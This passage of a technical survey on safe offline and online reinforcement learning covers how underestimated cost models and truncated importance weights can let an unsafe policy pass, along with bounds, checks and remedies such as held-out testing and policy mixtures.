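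The new method met the limit on all four robots and earned somewhat less reward than BCQ-Lag, an older method that uses a multiplier. But the comparison is weak evidence about underestimation. Imitating the log gave costs of 4 to 19 times the limit, so the log must contain many unsafe episodes, and a policy could inherit high costs from them without selecting any errors. BCQ-Lag did worse than imitation on three of the robots. Selecting underestimated costs would explain this, but so would favoring the fast episodes that earned the most reward. The new method also combines several safeguards, so we can't attribute its success to the higher cost estimate alone.

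### Experiments with new data

In online training, the algorithm keeps running its policy and adding the results to its data. If it favours an action because the predicted cost is too low, it will take that action, record the harm and correct the model. This should make the error easier to correct than with a fixed log, but the action may harm people or equipment first. Researchers can also run the current policy many times and compare its predicted and actual costs.

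Wu and colleagues compared predicted and actual costs on two simulated robot tasks. They trained a policy using a standard algorithm with a multiplier, and at intervals they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs. The predictions were far too low, and the policy often violated its limit. The algorithm reused data from earlier versions of the policy, which Wu and colleagues say increases the prediction error.

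Their remedy was to train four or six cost models from different starting points and use

average prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions

with k usually 0.5. They also made the penalty respond more strongly when this figure moved away from the limit. Without the added term (k = 0), violations were much more common, and on two navigation tasks training never reached a policy that met the limit. If k was too large, the reward suffered. This test is more informative than a comparison between unrelated methods, because it changes only the cost estimate.

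The remedy was less reliable when costs were sparse. On one of the navigation tasks, where a robot must press the right button and avoid obstacles, even the raised estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training. The models may have made similar predictions because none was trained on many examples of harm, so their disagreement raised the estimate only slightly.

Wu and colleagues trained the competing algorithms more on the same data by increasing the number of updates per step of experience from 1 to 10 and 20. This raised the algorithms' reward but did not make them comply with the limit any better.

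They also tested their method on an advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, each of whom required a minimum return on spending. The platform could update its bidding policy only once a week. In the fourth week, the method missed the required return 17.3 percent of the time, compared with 19.5 to 23.1 percent for four other methods, and it brought in more than twice as much in payments as any of them. Violations were common here, so the result is little evidence about rare harms.

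Gao and colleagues found in 2025 that underestimation can also occur in algorithms that learn from data collected by the current policy, not just in those that reuse old data. They compared the cost predictions of two established algorithms, one with a multiplier and one without, with the average cost of 1,000 episodes. Both algorithms consistently underestimated cost across several tasks.

The MICE method stores situations in which the policy incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to similar ones. This extra cost grows when the measured error shows that predictions are too low and shrinks when it shows that they are too high. On eight tasks with a cost limit of 25, MICE had fewer violations than the methods it was compared with, and its reward was usually similar or better. Its predictions were also closer to the true costs.

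When Gao and colleagues replaced the memory with a constant addition of 3, 5 or 15, the reward fell, and adding 5 produced more violations than adding 3. Evidently, it matters which predictions are raised. MICE learns which ones to raise from costs the current policy has incurred, and an operator with only an old log doesn't have those costs for a new policy.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) looked more closely at sparse costs in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, training policies on five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10 and ten random seeds per test. Early in training, the algorithms underestimated cost and violated the limit. With their method, COX-Q, the error shrank toward zero as training continued, while the competing methods were either too cautious or unstable.

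COX-Q also restricts how far the policy may explore when exploration might increase cost. On the navigation tasks, removing this restriction made little difference, and reward and cost favored opposite directions of exploration in fewer than 10 percent of early steps. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimated cost is "the major bottleneck" when costs are sparse. The evidence supports this for these tasks, but it doesn't prove that low cost predictions caused the violations. The two occurred together early in training, when the policy also makes mistakes because it is untrained.

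Li and colleagues then tested simulated driving with a very strict cost limit of 0.01. Each crash, departure from the road or serious rule violation had a cost of 10, so the limit allows one failure per thousand episodes, ignoring discounting. In 2,000 test episodes per scenario, COX-Q failed 14 times at an intersection, 21 times at a T-junction and 103 times when overtaking, or between 7 and 52 times per thousand episodes. An earlier method from Wu and colleagues failed 24, 36 and 193 times. These failures don't measure underestimation, because Li and colleagues trained each method only once and set the limit low mainly to push cost down. They attribute the overtaking crashes partly to simulated cars that change lanes instantly and without warning.

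### When a poor cost model does little harm

Other evidence suggests that training can tolerate an inaccurate cost model. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) developed an offline method called BCRL and found that violations rose only slightly when they stopped training its cost model early. BCRL uses neither a multiplier nor an upper bound on cost, and it met the limit on average in all 38 tasks of a standard benchmark.

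BCRL's design helps explain this. It first learns the lowest future cost that any policy could achieve after each action, ignoring reward. It then trains the policy for reward, using only action-budget pairs whose budget covers that lowest cost. Training the policy never changes the cost model, and no penalty weight falls when a predicted cost is too low. Both stages learn only from logged actions, which avoids the extrapolated predictions most likely to be badly wrong.

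BCRL can also react to real costs while the policy is running. In the version for predictable environments, each real cost reduces the remaining budget, so an underestimate at one step leads to more caution at the next. The version for random environments updates the budget from predicted costs instead, so it lacks this protection.

The benchmark's average costs were also below the limit, at 57, 67 and 81 percent of it in the three groups of tasks, so a moderate increase would not have pushed the averages over. Individual results varied much more. On one button-pressing task, the average cost was 79 percent of the limit, with a standard deviation of 210 percent.

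Stopping training early also causes a different kind of error from misspecification. It probably makes many of the model's cost estimates wrong, some too high and others too low, whereas the dangerous error in the running example affects one action that the policy has a reason to favour. A model whose training stopped early may still have learned which common actions are costly. This is easier to learn when harm is frequent, as in Brahmanage and Kumar's ship navigation data, where expert captains came too close to another vessel in 30 percent of cases.

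BCRL's guarantee depends on a correct cost model. If the model predicted a cost of 0.01 for the risky action and the budget was 0.01, the method would allow the action at every decision. In a one-step problem, the harm would occur before the budget could change, and the policy could reach a true cost of 0.20 even without a multiplier.

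## Bounds and checks against approving an unsafe policy, and what they cost

An operator can get a valid upper bound on cost from truncated weights by assuming the highest possible cost for whatever the truncation removed. When harm is rare, that assumption often raises the bound so much that even a harmless policy fails the check.

### Reversing the long tail

Truncating weighted costs is unsafe because costs are non-negative, so truncation can only lower their average. Chandak and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the largest possible cost from every recorded cost before weighting it. The differences are then zero or negative, so the long tail of weighted values is on the negative side, and truncating it can only raise the average. The largest possible cost is added back at the end.

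This works because correct weights average 1. For any constant ξ,

C(π) = ξ + E_μ[w (c − ξ)]

If costs lie between 0 and 1, setting ξ to 1 gives

C(π) = 1 − E_μ[w (1 − c)]

A truncated weight w̄ is never larger than w, so using it makes the subtracted term smaller:

C(π) ≤ 1 − E_μ[w̄ (1 − c)]

Theorem 5 in the paper puts this in terms of confidence intervals. The analyst computes an interval for the shifted values and adds ξ to both ends.

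Chandak and colleagues tested their intervals on simulated diabetes treatment, simulated recommendations and a small grid world, with 100 trials each. Intervals from this method contained the true value as often as guaranteed but could be very wide. Bootstrap intervals were narrower but could miss the true value more than the permitted 5 percent of the time.

### A charge for the removed weight

Multiplying out the bound gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

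upper value = E_μ[w̄ c] + (1 − E_μ[w̄])

The first term is the truncated weighted estimate. The second is the weight that truncation removed, multiplied by the maximum cost of 1. This second term equals the upper bound on missing cost that Tangri and Calliess derived, so the correction adds that bound to the estimate. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) uses the same correction in a study of advertising on the search engine Bing, except that it sets large weights to zero instead of capping them.

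One might hope that a good cost model would reduce the charge. Suppose the analyst starts from the doubly robust estimate with truncated weights. The part of the model's error that remains is E_μ[(w − w̄)(c − ĉ)]. Without further assumptions, all the analyst knows about c is that it is at most 1, so the safe addition is E_μ[(w − w̄)(1 − ĉ)]. The total is

E_μ[w ĉ] + E_μ[w̄ (c − ĉ)] + E_μ[(w − w̄)(1 − ĉ)] = E_μ[w̄ c] + 1 − E_μ[w̄]

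Every term containing ĉ cancels, so the model doesn't change the upper value on average, though it can still make the result less noisy. A misspecified model therefore can't cause a false pass here, but even an excellent one can't help a safe policy pass.

In the running example with a threshold of 10, the truncated weighted estimate averages 0.0038 and the weights average 0.91. The removed weight is 0.09, so the upper value is 0.0938 before any allowance for sampling error. A policy with the same action probabilities that never caused harm would still get an upper value of 0.09, so no policy with these probabilities can pass a limit below 0.09 at this threshold.

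The analyst also has to allow for sampling error. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, use an empirical Bernstein bound, which adds

√(2s² ln(2/δ)/n) + 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

to the average of n values. Here s² is their sample variance, b is the largest value possible and δ is the permitted error rate. The term with b doesn't depend on whether the log contains a large value, so a log without harm can't shrink it. For the earlier log of 2,000 decisions with two harmless risky actions, this term alone is 0.43 with full weights, while the normal approximation gave an upper bound of 0.0037.

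The table applies the bound with δ = 0.05 to logs that contain exactly the expected amount of harm. It assumes the operator knows both policies and can calculate the average weight exactly.

| Threshold τ | Removed weight | Upper value before sampling error | Bound with 10,000 decisions | Bound with 1,000,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.103 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.106 | 0.094 |
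| 50 | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.124 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.146 | 0.027 |

All these bounds correctly reject the policy. But with 10,000 decisions, the lowest bound in the table comes from truncating almost everything. It is close to what the operator would get by assuming that the risky action always causes harm, so the log adds almost no information.

A safe policy would need far more data to pass. If the risky action were no more harmful than the others, the policy's true cost would be 0.002, and this bound would fall below 0.01 only after about 125,000 decisions with full weights. The exact count described earlier needs about 36,000 decisions, because it treats the other actions' cost as known and uses the fact that each outcome is either harmful or not.

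The charge also covers actions that the logging policy never took. Their weight is missing from the average, so the formula assigns them the maximum cost instead of treating them as harmless. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) applies a similar principle to rewards, assigning the worst outcome to situations where the log has no overlap with the new policy.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* recommends reporting the two sources of uncertainty separately. With a threshold of 10 and 10,000 decisions, sampling error adds about 0.013 to the upper value in the example, and the removed weight adds 0.09. More data from the same policy would reduce only the sampling error. The operator has to collect data differently to reduce the amount added by the removed weight without making the estimate noisier.

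### Tighter bounds and their assumptions

Replacing the sharp cap with a logarithm can recover some of this loss. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024) do this in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, so a record's influence keeps growing with its weight, but slowly. They define cost as negative reward, between −1 and 0, so shrinking a weighted cost moves it toward zero, the worst value. An analyst with harm costs between 0 and 1 has to subtract 1 from each before using their formula and add 1 to the result. Otherwise, the smoothing would understate the harm.

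They prove that their bound is tighter than its competitors. In the running example with 10,000 decisions, the bound is about 0.072 with the best smoothing setting, compared with 0.103 in the table above. For a completely harmless policy with the same action probabilities, it is still about 0.058, nearly six times the limit.

Self-normalised bounds avoid truncation altogether. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights, which keeps an estimated reward between 0 and 1. Their lower bound on reward has the form

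B × (estimate − ε) − √(x/(2n))

where B is at most 1 and shrinks as the policies diverge, ε allows for noise, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x). They compute B and ε by simulating fresh actions from the logging policy. The allowance for noise therefore reflects large weights that could have occurred, even if the actual log has none.

In a test on a synthetic problem with 10,000 records, the bound was below the true value in all 100 repetitions. It was also considerably tighter than three other valid bounds when the permitted error rate was 10 percent or less. A competing method based on empirical likelihood came much closer to the true value on average but exceeded it too often.

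An operator can't directly apply this bound to rare harms. The proof assumes that exactly one action in each situation has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. If the reward is the absence of harm, only one action per situation would be safe, but most actions in a typical safety log are safe. Kuzborskij and colleagues say that an upper bound should be possible in principle, but they didn't develop one.

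Even if the assumption held, the last term would make small limits hard to pass. At 95 percent confidence x is about 3.7, so with 10,000 decisions this term alone is 0.0136, and no policy could pass a limit of 0.01 even with perfect overlap. The number of decisions needed to shrink this term to the limit d grows with the square of 1/d, so a limit a hundred times smaller needs ten thousand times as many decisions.

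An upper estimate built from several cost models, like the one Wu and colleagues used in training, fails when all the models make the same error. If none of them distinguishes the risky action from the others, their predictions for it are similar and all far too low.

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, give some evidence that agreement between safety models is a poor guide to policy safety. They trained several models on the same comparisons between short clips of robot behaviour. When they used the models to reweight individual steps, agreement did not predict whether the resulting policy was safe, and some tasks with the most consistent models were among the failures.

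### Checking the evidence behind an estimate

Valid bounds are often too loose to be useful, so an operator may also want to examine the records behind an estimate. The simplest check is to count the logged decisions with large weights and the harms among them. Because the decisions can be grouped by weight, an analyst doesn't need to know in advance which action is dangerous.

In a log of 10,000 decisions from the running example, about ten have weights above 10, and two of those cause harm. The exact one-sided 95 percent limits on the probability of harm in such decisions are 0.037 and 0.51. The policy's cost could therefore be as low as 0.0055 or as high as 0.053, so the log is too short to show whether the policy is safe, even though the doubly robust estimate is close to the truth. The count also misses unrecorded harm, and pooling many rare actions can hide one dangerous action among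 safe ones.

Effective sample size condenses the weights into a single number:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Kuzborskij and colleagues interpret the effective sample size as the number of records from the new policy that would give an equally good estimate. For a log of 2,000 decisions with two risky actions, it is about 185. In 185 decisions, the new policy would take about 18 risky actions and cause about 4 harms, but the log has only two risky actions and probably no harm from them. The effective sample size measures how unequal the weights are but doesn't account for how rare the harm is.

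The effective sample size can also be highest when the evidence is worst. About 14 percent of logs with 2,000 decisions contain no risky actions. Every weight in such a log is 0.9, so the effective sample size is 2,000, the maximum. The average weight does reveal that risky actions are missing, so an analyst should always report both figures.

Plotting the truncated weighted estimate against the truncation threshold can reveal whether truncation is responsible for a pass. An estimate that is still rising at the highest threshold, as in the example, is a warning. It helps to plot the estimate's upper value as well. In the example, the estimate and its upper value are 0.0038 and 0.0938 at a threshold of 10, 0.0118 and 0.0618 at 50, and both 0.0218 at 100. However, if the log has no harmful instance of the risky action, the estimate stays nearly flat at every threshold, which is falsely reassuring.

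Residuals are more informative when the analyst looks only at heavily weighted decisions. Suppose a risky action was taken ten times and caused harm twice. If the model's predicted cost of 0.01 were right, two or more harms would occur in only about 0.4 percent of such samples. If the true cost were 0.20, they would occur in about 62 percent. Ten records are too few to estimate the action's cost, but they are enough to show that the model is badly wrong.

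Simulations by Yang and colleagues show why estimates for people with an extreme chance of treatment need their own check. When overlap was poor and the outcome model was wrong, the doubly robust estimate's error averaged 5.08 in size for these people and 0.16 for the rest.

A residual check can't detect a factor missing from the log, such as frailty in the earlier clinic example. It can also fail if the analyst overestimates the logging probability, because the risky decisions then have small weights and may fall outside the group being examined.

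### A final test on unused data

An operator who has searched through many policies needs to test the chosen one on records not used in the search. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the log to choose one candidate and the rest to test it once. If the candidate fails, their algorithm returns no policy, as does the method from Chittepu and colleagues.

This removes the effect of selection but leaves the weaknesses of the test itself. In the earlier example, an operator who tested three dangerous candidates on the same 2,000 decisions had a 96 percent chance that at least one would falsely pass. Testing a single candidate on four fifths of that log reduces the chance to about 73 percent. That is still higher than the 67 percent for one candidate on the full log, because the smaller test set is more likely to contain no harm from the risky action.

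An operator can test several candidates on the same held-out data by making each test stricter. Kuzborskij and colleagues show that, for N policies, x in their bound becomes x + ln N. In the empirical Bernstein bound, testing ten candidates with a total error rate of 5 percent raises ln(2/δ) from 3.7 to 6.0, which would take about 62 percent more data to offset. This correction doesn't cover an operator who sees a candidate fail, adjusts it and tests it again on the same records.

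Experiments by Thomas and colleagues suggest how much more data a valid bound needs. On the hill-climbing car problem, their valid method could improve the policy with 900 logged episodes, or 400 when they restricted how far the new policy could move from the old one. The bootstrap version needed as few as 50. Less than 0.6 percent of the policies it approved there were worse than the baseline, well below the permitted 5 percent. But the bootstrap was used to compute a lower bound on reward, so this result isn't evidence that it would be as reliable for a rare cost.

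### Logging the risky action more often

If the log has too few risky actions, the operator can have the existing policy take them more often. In the running example, raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 reduces the weight from 100 to 10. The logging policy's cost rises from 0.0022 to 0.0040, which is still within the limit. The operator then needs about 1,500 decisions, instead of 15,000, for a 95 percent chance of logging at least one harmful instance.

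When the risky action is logged more often, the standard deviation of the doubly robust estimate falls to a tenth of the true cost after about 42,000 decisions instead of 410,000. Both logs contain about 80 harmful instances of the action, so the extra information per decision comes from causing those harms sooner. An operator may be able to stop well before that point, because a few harms are enough to show that the action is dangerous.

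Such an experiment is acceptable where each harm is small or reversible, such as showing an irrelevant advertisement. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* describes one on Bing that randomly varied the minimum scores advertisements needed for a prominent position. Most of these minimums were between about half and 1.7 times their normal level. The experiment covered 22 million pages of search results over five weeks.

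Estimates from the resulting log were accurate for separate traffic with minimum scores 18 percent lower. Uncertainty grew sharply for changes outside the range the experiment had explored. The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements per page but had no statistically significant effect on clicks or revenue.

Jagerman and colleagues collect new data more cautiously, using an algorithm that deploys a new policy only when a lower bound on its reward is at least as high as an upper bound on the current policy's reward. The new policy then generates its own records, which can support a further change. To apply this method to costs, the operator would require an upper bound on the new policy's cost to be below the limit.

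The guarantee of at least 1 − 2δ applies to any one moment, but the algorithm checks after every decision, so the chance of at least one mistake over a long run may be higher than 2δ. If the first bound is too wide for any new policy to pass, the process never starts.

### Asking experts about actions not taken

An expert may be able to predict what would have happened if the logging policy had acted differently. Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, call such predictions counterfactual annotations and compare three ways to add them to a doubly robust estimate. The first uses them only to train the outcome model. The second uses them only in the weighted correction, as if they were additional records, and the third uses them in both places.

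If the weights are correct and overlap meets the minimum condition, the first method is right on average even when the annotations are biased, because it still uses real outcomes to correct the model. The annotators' errors carry over into the other two methods.

Suppose experts in the running example think the risky action's cost is 0.05 when it is really 0.20. Training the model on their annotations raises the direct estimate from 0.0028 to 0.0068, and the correction with full weights brings the average to 0.0218. Suppose the analyst instead treats the annotations as records, one for the untaken option in every decision, and counts each as much as the real outcome. The experts then supply 99.9 percent of the evidence about the risky action. The estimate averages 0.0068, a false pass that more data of the same kind would not correct.

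Mandyam and colleagues tested the estimators on two medical simulators and one set of hospital records. In the first simulator, an app decides whether to send a message encouraging someone to walk. In the second, a doctor chooses among eight treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They added bias and noise to the annotations and gave some outcome models the wrong inputs. Bias in the annotations harmed the estimates more than noise did. The method that used annotations only in the outcome model was the most robust, and its error was the lowest or close to it across the tests.

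The hospital records covered patients who received intravenous potassium. The logged decisions came from patients without kidney disease. The new policy was the one doctors used for patients with kidney disease, who usually got lower doses. The outcome was whether the patient's potassium was in the normal range two hours later. OpenAI's o1 model supplied the annotations by predicting potassium levels after doses the patients had not received.

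With 100 annotations, the model-only method had the lowest error of all the estimators. Its error fell at first as annotations were added, then levelled off. The other two methods' errors stayed high.

These outcomes were common, so the tests don't show whether experts can judge the probability of a rare harm. The guarantee also requires correct, untruncated weights. With a truncation threshold of 10 and the experts' answer of 0.05, the doubly robust estimate in the example averages 0.0083, which is still a false pass. An answer of 0.15 would give 0.0173 and reveal the violation. For an action with no logged data, the result depends entirely on the experts.

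Experts can also supply general rules instead of individual predictions. For example, Xue and colleagues' method starts from a written description of what is unsafe.

### Staying close to the logging policy

An operator can also reduce the evidence needed by making a smaller change. Thomas and colleagues consider mixtures that follow the new policy with probability α and the old one otherwise. In the running example, a mixture with α = 0.07 takes the risky action in about 0.8 percent of decisions. If the operator knows the other actions have a cost of 0.002, this mixture meets the limit even if every risky action causes harm.

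The 7 percent mixture gives up 93 percent of the new policy's gain in reward. An operator who knew the true costs could set α to about 0.40 and still meet the limit. But the mixture takes the risky action eight times as often as the old policy, so its log will provide better evidence for the next step.

Many training methods limit the average distance between the two policies. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a common version, which maximises reward subject to a cost limit and a cap on the divergence from the logging policy. An average distance can miss a large change in a rare action. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of this distance, is 0.37 in the running example but only 0.0036 in the earlier example with a limit of 0.0001, although the policy's cost is about twice its limit in both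 examples.

A cap on the largest weight gives a firmer guarantee. If no weight exceeds k, then

C(π) = E_μ[w c] ≤ k × C(μ)

The operator can estimate the logging policy's own cost, C(μ), without weights or a cost model. A log of 10,000 decisions from the example has about 22 harmful events, which gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about 0.0031 on C(μ). Any policy whose weights are all below about 3.2 therefore meets the limit of 0.01. Such a policy could take the risky action in at most 0.32 percent of decisions, compared with 10 percent for the policy the operator wanted.

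Yang and colleagues' advice to study only cases with adequate overlap is also useful here, provided the operator restricts deployment to the same cases. The operator can use the new policy for decisions that the log covers well and keep the old policy for the rest.

### Declining to approve

If none of these remedies is available, the operator can refuse to approve the policy. Refusal is an ordinary result of a valid test on a short log, and it doesn't mean the policy is dangerous.

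Experiments by Haroon and Fleming show how often a cautious procedure may refuse certification. Their method scores logged robot episodes for safety, selects the highest-scoring ones and trains a policy to imitate them. Before training, it checks a random sample of 200 episodes from the log, each labelled as within or over the cost budget. It certifies the selection only if a statistical test supports the claim that at most a quarter of the selected episodes are over budget. The certificate applies to the training data and does not bound the policy's cost.

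The method certified 4 of 15 tasks and refused the other 11. It still trained policies on those 11, using a conservative selection that it marked as uncertified. In simulation, the average cost was within the budget on all four certified tasks and on eight of the refused ones, so most of the refusals involved policies that turned out to be safe.

Haroon and Fleming also caution that their error rate is the chance that the procedure both issues a certificate and is wrong. If certificates are rare, the share of them that are wrong may be higher than this rate. The same is true of a safety test for policies. Suppose an operator tests 100 candidates, 90 of them unsafe, and the test approves 5 percent of unsafe policies and 30 percent of safe ones. On average it approves 4.5 unsafe policies and 3 safe ones, so 60 percent of the approved policies violate the limit despite the test's 5 percent error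 rate.
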